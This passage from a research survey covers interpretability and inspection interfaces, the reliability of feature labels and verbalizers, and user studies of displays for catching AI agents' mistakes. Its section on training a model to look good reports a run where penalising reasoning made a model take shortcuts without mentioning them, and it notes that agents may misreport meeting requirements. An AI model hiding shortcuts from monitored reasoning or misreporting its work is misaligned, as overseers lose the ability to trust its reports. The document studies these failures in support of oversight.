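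The grammar's rules therefore connect explanations that complement each other. After seeing one prediction broken into parts, a user can look at a variable's profile or check which variables matter to the model overall. After viewing a variable's profile for one case, the user can check how common the variable's values are or compare the profile with the average one.

Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate this on a model that valued Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million. Splitting the prediction into each variable's contribution shows that only age lowered his value. The profile for age shows that his predicted value would vary more than threefold between the youngest and oldest ages. The age distribution shows that most players in the data are younger than he is, so the model may be unreliable for players of his age. The average profile also falls with age, and the next step is to check whether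 the original data has the same pattern. The first explanation alone would not have shown that the model had few players like Ronaldo to learn from.

The grammar's accompanying software, modelStudio, calculates explanations in advance and puts them in an interactive dashboard. The software came first, in 2019, and its makers describe it as a foundation for the grammar. Wilkinson's charts and the Labrador interfaces developed in the same order.

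A later version of the paper adds a user study. Thirty people, mostly students with some experience of machine learning, judged whether a model's predictions of kidney injury were correct for twelve hospital patients with COVID-19. The model was wrong about six. For each patient, participants first saw a breakdown of how each variable had affected the prediction. The second screen added a profile of the most important variable. The third added a profile of another variable and Shapley values, a different way of dividing a prediction among its variables. Participants could revise their judgment at each step.

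| | One explanation | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdicts** | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| **Verdicts marked "definitely"** | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

Overall accuracy rose by 13.6 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002 on one test and 0.004 on another). Blanket suspicion can't explain the gain, since rejecting every prediction would score only 50%. Some of it came from people answering "I don't know" less often (5.2%, down from 12.8%). Excluding those answers, accuracy still rose from 59.9% to 69.4%.

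Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the second explanation. The last two explanations together added 2.2 points, and accuracy fell for three of the twelve patients when participants saw them. For one patient, 10% of participants were right after one explanation, 53% after two and 33% after four. Of the 21 people who commented on possible problems, 15 said that too many explanations risked overloading the user.

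Everyone in the study saw the same patient three times, so some participants may have improved because they had longer to think. A comparison group that saw the first explanation on all three screens would have shown whether this happened.

The study also did not test the grammar's rules. The researchers fixed the sequence of explanations, so participants never chose their own next step, and no group received a sequence that the grammar forbids. The result supports showing more than one explanation, but it is still unknown whether this grammar selects better follow-up questions than an analyst would.

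The grammar was published in a journal in 2023. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025), which is mainly about large general-purpose models, presents it as a way to organise the exploration of models and repeats the warning about overwhelming users. The grammar's methods would need adapting for prompts, because they were designed for tables, where a user can change a patient's blood test result and leave everything else alone. A prompt isn't divided into columns, and changing one word may change the meaning of the rest.

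### Blocks for the system around the model

Symphony and modelStudio examine a model and its data, but a working AI system usually has other parts too. A résumé screener might discard incomplete applications before the model scores the rest, then apply a company rule to the scores. Explaining the model's scores wouldn't help an applicant whose application had already been discarded.

Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025), in *Composable Building Blocks for Controllable and Transparent Interactive AI Systems*, propose structural blocks, which represent the steps of an AI system, and visual blocks, which explain those steps. In their prototype, which predicts heart disease, a filter rejects unsuitable inputs, a splitter passes the data to three different models, an aggregator combines the answers, and a final block can override a harmful decision. Users can inspect the system by viewing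 this sequence and opening an explanation of an individual model. They can also oversee it by editing the rules of the filter and the override.

Each structural block also has an interface for other programs, so a language model can query the same system the user sees on screen. For example, a user could ask the language model why the final answer differed from that of one of the three models.

The developer decides which steps to represent and how to describe them, so the diagram can leave out a step that affects the result. Vanbrabant and colleagues call their architecture preliminary and report no user study.

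### Shared parts for language models

Symphony, which appeared seven months before ChatGPT, could display images, audio and tables, but not text. A team that teaches machine learning asked for text support, and Bäuerle and colleagues replied that someone might add it. The nearest equivalent for language models is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring and steering what happens inside them.

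Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a role-playing game whose players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, as Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. But the game served only one narrow research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024 to build tools for researchers more generally.

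By November 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data on over 40 models. Each feature has a dashboard with the texts that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely, and a box for trying out new text. Every dashboard has its own link, and other websites can embed it. Neuronpedia also hosts the interface for Circuit Tracer.

Neuronpedia consists of separate services. One runs the language model and another draws the screen, and a developer can replace the first without changing the second as long as the replacement accepts the same requests. Its developers have done this. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was running several models on nnsight, an outside library. By August, its developers had written their own engine for all production work, which Lin (2026) describes in *Introducing: interp-engine*.

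The new engine has 34 standard points where researchers can read or change a model's activations, and they work for designs as different as GPT-2 and Gemma 4. This makes comparisons fairer, because the displays for two models that behave alike may still differ if one team measures before a layer's output joins the residual stream and the other measures after. Standard parts also help expose mistakes. When the developers checked their engine against others on more than 50 models, they found several incorrect outputs in the other engines.

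A shared file format saves work too. Michael Kenney built a tool that searches attribution graphs for small recurring patterns of connections, a technique from systems biology. The tool opens any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so Kenney didn't need to write software to generate the graphs.

Reuse has limits. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the problems that arose when Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The existing software for labelling neurons produced descriptions such as "snippets of code", which is true of everything that model reads. Ordinary samples of Python contained comments and names the model had never learned, which made the dashboards hard to interpret. The neurons' negative activations were also meaningful, as well as their positive ones. For example, one neuron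 responded positively to the keyword "for" and negatively to a function that sorts lists. The developers had to write a new labeller, simplify the sample code and design a new dashboard that shows both directions.

Neuronpedia also shares Symphony's main gap. *DECODE* (2026), which describes a tool for finding faulty explanations of features, notes that Neuronpedia offers little guidance about which of its thousands of features to inspect for such faults. Users can search for a concept they already have in mind, but those looking for faulty explanations have to start more or less at random.

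### Interfaces built on request

When Neuronpedia became open source in March 2025, Lin gave a single prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which built a new app called Steerify from Neuronpedia's components without any corrections. A year later, Lin and colleagues wrote that building an interpretability tool often takes a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt. They thought it was harder to find the tools that people had already made, so they launched a public directory.

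Language models can also build an interface for a single question. *Generative UI* (2026) describes a system that takes about a minute to turn any prompt into an interactive page, which may include maps, images or a simulation. Human raters overwhelmingly preferred the results to both raw text and an ordinary chatbot's formatted text, although the system is still less competent than human experts. Preference is a poor guide for inspection, because in the study of neuron groups by Zhang and colleagues, people were about as confident with the display that misled them as with the one that worked.

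A more relevant test concerns what-if tools, which let someone change an input and see how a result changes. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write the code for 150 of these tools. An automated judge checked whether each interface matched the question. The models usually got the outcome and the type of analysis right, and their most common errors involved the user's goal and constraints.

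These errors are hard to notice because code that omits a constraint can still run normally. Suppose an auditor wants to know how an applicant's score would change with five more years of experience, holding age constant. A generated page might have a working slider for experience that also raises the age. The auditor would get a plausible number, but it would include the effect of the change in age.

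In the paper's alternative, the language model writes a declarative specification, a short formal description of the analysis, and software builds the interface from it. This makes the grammar useful in practice, because a specification can have a required field for constraints that an auditor can check without reading the program.

KnowThyself (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these systems made for inspecting language models. A user uploads a model and asks a question in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the question, a router sends it to a specialised module, and the user gets an interactive visualization with an explanation. In their abstract, Prasai, Du and colleagues say that this lowers technical barriers, but they give no measurement of whether users reach better conclusions about the model.

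Image editing provides some evidence about how people respond to controls that an AI has chosen for them. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that picks suitable sliders when a user asks for a change, such as a more dramatic picture. Twelve practitioners strongly preferred these controls to ones they had set up themselves, yet reported feeling significantly less in control. They could adjust every slider, but often couldn't tell why the program had chosen it. A photographer can at least judge the result by looking at the picture, but an auditor has no such check when an AI leaves a panel out of an inspection tool.

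That would be a bigger problem if the system under inspection also chose the display. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that coding agents should present whatever makes their work easiest to check. For a program that processes data, this might be a summary of how it handled missing values, and for a website, the page itself. This would save a lot of reading, but an agent that overlooks a problem is unlikely to build a display that reveals it. If the agent in the aquarium task didn't recognise that it was assuming where the family lived, it would have had no reason to include residency in the display.

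### Cheap to build, slow to test

Components and code-writing models have made it faster to build the interfaces in a design space. At a minute per interface, a model could build all twelve displays in the aquarium grid in twelve minutes. Teams therefore have less excuse for trying only their first idea than they did when building was slow. But testing the displays with people would take as long as ever, so a team could quickly build all twelve and still not know which to use.

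Components can make those tests more informative, because a researcher can change one part and keep the rest of the display the same. Bäuerle and colleagues, for example, could have given some people Symphony with the grouping tool and others the same dashboard without it, then counted how many in each group found the duplicated icons. Baniecki and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by adding explanations in stages. They found that the second explanation was worth adding but the next two barely were, which they couldn't have learned from the software alone.

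## Can an interface be trusted if its parts are unreliable?

A grammar can guarantee that the parts of an interface fit together, but not that what they show is true. Chart grammars such as Vega-Lite have the same limitation, but charts usually start from measured data, while an inspection tool has to estimate most of what it displays. The activations are exact, but the labels that give them meaning are guesses, and so are the attributions. If the guesses are bad, a systematic search of the design space will turn up many well-formed interfaces that mislead people.

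### Two doubts from 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised this objection to its own interfaces. It first questioned whether a neuron means much the same thing across images, and whether the neuron's picture shows that meaning accurately. It replied that many GoogLeNet neurons had seemed meaningful in earlier work, which checked the range of real images that activated each neuron and generated varied pictures for it. An interface could show several pictures for neurons that mixed unrelated ideas. The article added that a detector can be useful without being perfect.

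The second doubt was whether attribution makes sense at all, because a network's output can depend on several things in combination. Suppose a network recognises a wedding only when it detects both a veil (a) and a cake (b), so that the score is y = a × b, and both activations are 1. If both start at zero and the veil's activation rises first, the score stays at zero until the cake's rises too, so the cake gets all the credit. In the opposite order, the veil gets it all. The simple formula behind the Labrador interfaces gives the veil and the cake 1 × 1 = 1 each, for a total of 2, although the score is only 1.

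The article replied that this hardly matters between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear. Over longer distances, it reported that attribution from high-level features had been more consistent than attribution from pixels. It also suggested that an interface could show how much an attribution depends on the order. These replies relied heavily on experience with one network, and later tests gave less favourable results.

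In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network has learned, and redrew its saliency maps. Some methods produced different maps, as they should. Others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Such a map can outline a dog clearly whether or not the network can recognise dogs.

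Feature visualization had mixed results. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that excite part of a network and asked which of two new photographs would excite it too. People were right 82% of the time with pictures generated by feature visualization and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The generated pictures helped, but the photographs that the 2018 article had passed over helped more for this task. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations showed whatever the builders chose, without changing how the networks handled ordinary photographs.

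### The newer parts

Sparse autoencoders are hard to check because nobody has a list of the features a real model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is a problem for an auditor, who is often looking for something rare and may conclude from a missing feature that the model doesn't have it.

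Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while holding some components at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. Two teams could therefore build the same interface to the same model and show their users mostly different features.

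Steering is unreliable too. The same paper cites work in which steering with autoencoder features did worse than prompting the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried steering by editing their verbalizer's description of a model's apparent plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the change back into activations, and added it to the model. This worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A failed control probably does less harm than a wrong label, because the user can often see from the output that it failed.

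Verbalizers write fluent English, so their errors are the easiest to believe. Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for writing descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it, much as a number plate identifies a car without describing it.

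*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four verbalizers released by Anthropic and found that between 76% and 93% of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the inspected model had read. For one passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, a verbalizer gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. In verbalizers trained for the study, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

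These percentages aren't error rates for descriptions of the model's internal state. A model might infer that a user is a nurse when the text never says so, and a verbalizer that reported this would be correct but unsupported by the text. The descriptions were also informative enough that another model, which saw only the description, correctly answered 79–86% of questions about the original text, such as its sentiment and tense. The Jonn Hart description correctly identifies the passage's theme as someone's full name, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes for this reason.

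A description can also come from the verbalizer instead of the inspected model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, and used two other kinds of verbalizer to read those facts from its activations. Both verbalizers scored zero when the attributes were invented as well as the people. When the researchers instead taught the facts to the verbalizer and not to the inspected model, one verbalizer gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the inspected model had learned these facts.

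*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tools help a reader predict what a model will do, using AI systems as the readers. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code and said that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The readers had to predict whether an edit like this would change the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders and two kinds of verbalizer did not improve their predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools sometimes supplied a useful clue, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled the reader.

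The same kinds of tools had helped AI auditors in earlier tests find odd behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. So the tools may be better at finding a planted fault than at explaining an everyday mistake. People might also use them differently than the AI readers did.

### How errors add up

Suppose an interface names a feature and shows how much it contributed to an answer. The label is right 80% of the time, the attribution is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Out of 100 such displays:

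| | Attribution right | Attribution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 64 | 16 |
| **Label wrong** | 16 | 4 |

The 16 displays in the bottom left may be the most troublesome because they point to the feature that mattered but mislabel it. Someone repairing a résumé screener would find that feature but draw the wrong conclusion about it.

An explanation is less likely to be entirely right the more parts it depends on. If errors are independent, an explanation that depends on ten labels, each right 80% of the time, has all ten right only about 11% of the time. For two parts to both be right 90% of the time, each must be right about 95% of the time.

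The label's errors and the attribution's errors may not be independent. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right on 80% of inputs when they always fail together, and on 60% when they never do. In either case, the combined display is no more reliable than its less reliable part.

### When a second method helps

The multiplication applies when a reader needs both parts to be right. When two parts answer the same question, the second can expose errors in the first.

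If two methods each judge whether a feature mattered, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors, then out of 100 cases, on average, both are right in 64 and both are wrong in 4. So when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 of 68 cases). They disagree in the other 32 cases, and the user knows to investigate those.

This benefit shrinks quickly if the methods share a weakness. Suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but both are wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 4. They now agree in 90 cases and are right in 75 of those, or 83%. That is hardly better than one method alone, though the agreement would still look reassuring on screen.

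A designer should pair methods that fail for different reasons. Asking one verbalizer about several neighbouring tokens helps somewhat, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims are more likely to be true, but all the answers come from the same model. They had better evidence when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked at the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated replies. They could check this fault directly in the data, without relying on the verbalizer.

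Šekrst and Geld use a different experiment as their standard. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an attribution graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answers "Austin". Researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the features had been mislabeled, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. Šekrst and Geld add that even this standard is limited, because the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original.

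Some interfaces already contain a check of this kind. The Labrador interface pairs each channel's picture with a heatmap. If the picture shows a floppy ear and the heatmap covers the grass, something is wrong. A list of channels and scores alone would hide the problem. Composition can therefore make an interface more trustworthy than its parts, depending on which parts the designer combines. The grammar has no rule for choosing them.

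### True displays that people misread

Jonn Hart's three invented names are an example of a false display. An accurate display can also mislead people. For example, someone who sees a high activation for grass may wrongly conclude that the grass decided the answer.

Even people who build models professionally can misread the tools that explain them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools for explaining models and surveyed 197 more. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the visualizations showed.

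The tests of verbalizers suggest one way misreadings can arise. Karvonen and colleagues looked at cases where an edit changed a model's behaviour. The verbalizer's output nearly always mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of these cases. In the rest, readers had to infer the connection themselves and could easily get it wrong.

People can easily read too much into descriptions written in ordinary language. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente's team edited a description so that the model's graders penalised even numbers instead of rewarding them. Steering the model with the difference between the two versions changed its choices, which the team took as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows only that the internal state affects the choice, and that the state might equally represent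 the instructions. They worry that a regulator who has read about AI's "true thoughts" in the press will treat a suspicious description as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

A false display needs a better method, or a second one to check it, while a misread display needs better wording or a better layout. To find out which problem an interface has, researchers could take a small network they already understand, show people displays of it, and ask what the displays imply. If people draw false conclusions when every display is correct, the presentation is at fault. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* sets much the same standard, that an interface's explicit information shouldn't lead users to false conclusions. Mackinlay had already set this standard for charts.

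### Training a model to look good

The errors described so far have been accidental. Training a model on what an interface shows can reward changes to the model that make the display wrong. Suppose a company penalises its résumé screener whenever the display attributes part of a score to an applicant's name. Training can lower the penalty by making the screener ignore names, or by spreading the influence of names over many features, each too weak to appear on the display. Both changes lower the penalty by the same amount and produce the same clean display.

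A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, is one of the easiest displays for a person to check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

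If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

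Such accidents have also happened outside Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes.

Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to attributions, feature labels and any other part of an inspection interface. A team that trains a model on one of these parts needs a different part to check the result, preferably one never used in training. This is a practical reason to want many kinds of parts, since a team with only one can't train on it and still trust it as a check.

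## Which displays help people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

Researchers can test displays of an agent's work more directly than displays of a network's internals, because they can often check whether the agent's answer was right. They can then show people different displays and count the mistakes people catch with each. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with few participants.

The usual starting point is the full trace. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing an agent that browses the web and runs code. The participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Together, person and agent still got the wrong result for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium prices. In six of the aquarium attempts,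 the agent estimated the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

Several participants doubted something they saw but didn't check it. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Displaying the process or the outcome

For their second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart is process-oriented, meaning it shows what the agent did and in what order. The checklist of requirements and assumptions is outcome-oriented, meaning it shows whether the answer meets the task's needs. The answer with citations combines both approaches. In all three, clicking an item opens the relevant screenshot, and the full trace stays available.

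Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Each display came with three tasks, two of which the agent had got wrong. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Flowchart | Citations | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers judged correctly (of 23)** | 9 (39%) | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
| **Right answers judged correctly (of 12)** | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 12 (100%) |
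| **Average time per task** | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

People were most accurate but slowest with the checklist. However, each display was tested on different tasks, which could explain the difference. If people caught 80% of the errors in easy tasks and 20% in hard ones regardless of the display, a display with two easy tasks would score 80%, and a display with one easy and one hard task would score 50%. Each display had only two wrong answers to catch, so a gap of 26 points could easily arise this way.

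Signal detection theory combines hit and false-alarm rates into d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is about 0.9 for the flowchart, 0.9 for citations and 2.1 for the checklist. Nobody rejected a right answer with the checklist, and the formula can't handle a rate of zero, so these figures use a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. On these figures, citations made people more suspicious than the flowchart did but no better at judging answers, and only the checklist improved their judgment. The estimates are rough because each display had only one right answer and participants could also reply that they had too little information to decide.

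Participants' preferences were a mixed guide to which displays helped people catch errors. On average, they liked the checklist best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first, even though people had missed many errors with it in the first study.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

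People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent finding the daily prices and the price of a pass, then comparing the totals. Anyone would take these steps, and they are still right even if the agent guessed one of the prices.

A sensible plan is good evidence of a right answer only if wrong answers tend to come from bad plans. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and that 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones come from sensible-looking plans. Seeing such a plan should then raise a reviewer's confidence in the answer from 50% to only 95 / (95 + 85) ≈ 53%. Participants seem to have given sensible plans much more weight than that.

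The presence of evidence had a similar effect. Some people accepted a wrong answer because every claim had a source, and some believed they had checked everything when they had skipped a screenshot. The checklist could also give false reassurance, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick.

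Hiding the agent's process altogether isn't a good solution either, because people also used it to find errors. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. People using the checklist complained that it lacked context, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for citations. This may partly explain why they did better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future work explore whether a display that leaves people unsatisfied makes them look harder.

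A larger experiment seems at first to contradict the flowchart result. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates a language model's solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

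| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The graph had the highest scores, although it is a process display like the flowchart, probably because it showed the errors. The researchers had planted a mistake in one of the arithmetic steps, and the graph showed every step with its numbers. The aquarium agent's mistakes were within steps, and an agent's flowchart leaves out most of what happened there. If that is the reason, a display needs to show the level of detail at which the system fails, which is easier in a diagram of five lines of arithmetic than in one of hundreds of clicks.

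Nine of the ten solutions in this experiment were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The results for locating the wrong step are better evidence, because rejecting every solution doesn't help a student find the mistake. All three interactive formats beat plain text, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. They also shared features that plain text lacked, such as a summary of the problem, so the experiment supports replacing plain text but not choosing a graph over highlighted text. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for verdicts, locations and times, which suggests a copying error in at least two of the three.

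### A checklist linked to the trace

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the passage and screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a plain version of Magentic-UI. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

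The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, a measure of the size of a difference. It begins with the difference between two averages and divides by the typical spread of the individual results:

d = (new average − old average) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation. For groups of equal size, s is √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. In small samples d tends to exaggerate the difference, so Hedges' g shrinks it slightly:

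g ≈ d × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

When participants correctly found an error, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the old display and 229.6 with the new one. The standard deviations were 62.9 and 60.5, so s is 61.7 and d is −41.2 / 61.7 = −0.67. Each display had 13 such results. For two separate groups, df is the total number of results minus two, so df is 24, the correction is 0.97, and g is −0.65. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that about 74% of results with the new display are faster than the old display's average.

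| | Old display | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time when people found an error** | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| **Correct verdicts** | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| **Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7)** | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose by two verdicts, from 35 correct verdicts out of 48 with the old display to 37 out of 48 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but accepted 22 of the 24 right answers with the old one and all 24 with the new one. So in this sample, the new display helped people catch the same number of mistakes sooner.

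The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence at 5.0 if it was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so their doubts could have helped someone decide which answers needed a second look. With the new display, the ratings were 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer helped tell them apart. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the green ticks, which were easy to see and sometimes wrong.

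These results are imprecise. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The 13 results per display also came from at most 12 people, so they aren't fully independent. This probably makes the true uncertainty larger. Participants could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. A study would need many more people to settle the question.

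### Looking up a fact or noticing a fault

Some other displays have produced much larger gains, but on easier tasks. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for people who run several long tasks at once. It divides each agent's trace into separate views, such as a feed of its actions and a timeline of how long each one took. Eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced, using AgentGUI for one trace and the agent's original dashboard for another. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration.

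Eight people are enough to show that an effect is consistent. The test measures how surprising the results would be if each person were equally likely to do better with either dashboard. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256 = 0.008. Zhao and colleagues report this value for questions about how the agent had spent its time, so all eight people were faster on these questions. For all questions together, the p-value was 0.023.

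But the study had only eight participants, whom Zhao and colleagues describe as a small and rather homogeneous group, so it can't establish how large the gain would be for other people. They also note that a low score of 50% with the original dashboard affected the accuracy comparison. Participants received guidance on where to find the relevant information, so they always knew what to look for. AgentGUI lets people redirect an agent while it runs, but the steering experiment used an AI manager instead of a person.

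VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching tree and marks failed steps in red, produced a similar result. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, half of them in VibeTrace and half in the original text log. They answered 95% correctly with the tree and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds instead of 100. But some questions asked about errors, such as where one occurred or what caused it, so participants knew there was an error to find. The family with the aquarium answer gets no such hint, and a red mark probably wouldn't help them either, because no command fails when an agent guesses.

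*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes a still smaller test, in which five participants searched for patterns such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They all used the two interfaces in the same order, so practice could explain some of any improvement. The tasks also suited a visual display. Like the tests of AgentGUI and VibeTrace, this one compared one new tool with one old one. Such a comparison can show that the new tool is better for certain questions, but not which of its features make it better.

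### Faults that give no warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the warning instead of the display. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python programs. The agent's code either was correct, had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks, or had a visible defect that failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

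Participants readily noticed the visible defects but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

This comparison overstates the effect of a warning alone, because participants couldn't finish a task until the checks passed. They had to deal with a visible defect but could submit a silent one. The comparison still suggests that warnings belong in the design space as a separate dimension. A passed check can also falsely reassure people. Participants read too much into the code having passed a test, much as people did with the green ticks in the linked checklist.

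The warning effect of a visible defect also seems to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, which varied greatly. Since the 11 cases came from only six people, the size of the drop is uncertain. If the effect is real, occasional warnings won't keep people alert for long.

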